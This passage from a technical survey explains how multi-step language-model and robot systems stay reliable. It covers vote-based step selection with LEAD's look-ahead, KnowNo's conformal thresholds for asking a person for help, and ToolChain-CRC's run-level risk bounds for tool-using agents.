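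Voting fails if the model prefers a wrong answer. If only 40% of votes on a step are correct and the rest agree on one mistake, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it 2% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The model o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, yet voting solved it in 16% of runs.

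Their remedy, when the votes disagree, is to have the model plan eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The system then votes on the move these plans imply. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may notice. This raised success to 56% with 12 pieces on each side, and success reached 76% with 13. But if all the first votes are for the same wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

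### Asking for help at the right moments

Another approach sets one threshold for the whole task, which avoids dividing the budget among the steps. An early example is KnowNo, a method for robots that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that the right answer clears it in new cases with a chosen probability. The method works as follows:

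1. At each step, a language model proposes several possible actions and gives each one a score.
2. Before deployment, the operator collects a few hundred example tasks with known correct actions. For each task, a program records the lowest score that the model gave to a correct action at any step.
3. The program sets the threshold so that this lowest score clears it in at least a share 1 − δ of tasks, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
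4. During a new task, the robot keeps every action that scores above the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

If the lowest-scoring correct action clears the threshold, so do the correct actions at all the other steps. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task, even if the steps depend on one another. It assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the examples, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It holds however poor the model's scores are, because the robot asks the person more often when the scores are poor.

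In a test where a real robot arm sorted three items of food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Longer tasks would probably need more help, because the lowest score over 50 steps is usually lower than the lowest over three, and a lower threshold leaves more actions to choose from.

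Later work tries to reduce these requests or send them elsewhere. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model so that fewer wrong actions clear the threshold, then applies the same guarantee. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes uncertain steps to a larger model instead of a person. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) does something similar with scores that are calibrated only on average, which it acknowledges is weaker than a conformal guarantee.

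*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) extends the conformal approach to agents that search for documents and use tools. The method combines the risk scores of all the steps into one score for the run, and accepts the run if that score is low enough. It can also raise an alarm during the run, using an e-process. It sets the threshold on past runs so that the probability of a run being both accepted and faulty is at most δ. The share of accepted runs that are faulty can be higher than δ. For example, if δ is 8% and the method accepts 40% of runs, up to a fifth of the accepted runs could be faulty.

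They compared this with a threshold based only on the final answer, in a question-answering test where finding the right document became harder after calibration. With the final-answer threshold, 12.2% of runs were both accepted and faulty, above the 8% target. With the threshold based on the whole run, the figure was 1.0%. Each method held back nearly 60% of runs. The test was a scripted simulation in which unsupported answers were designed to look confident, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

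The exact guarantee no longer holds once new runs differ from the old ones. Opoku and Banahene derive a looser bound that adds an allowance for such changes, and estimate that allowance in another simulated test. After the change, only 0.3% of runs were both accepted and faulty, but the typical allowance was 67.5 percentage points, which makes the bound almost useless.
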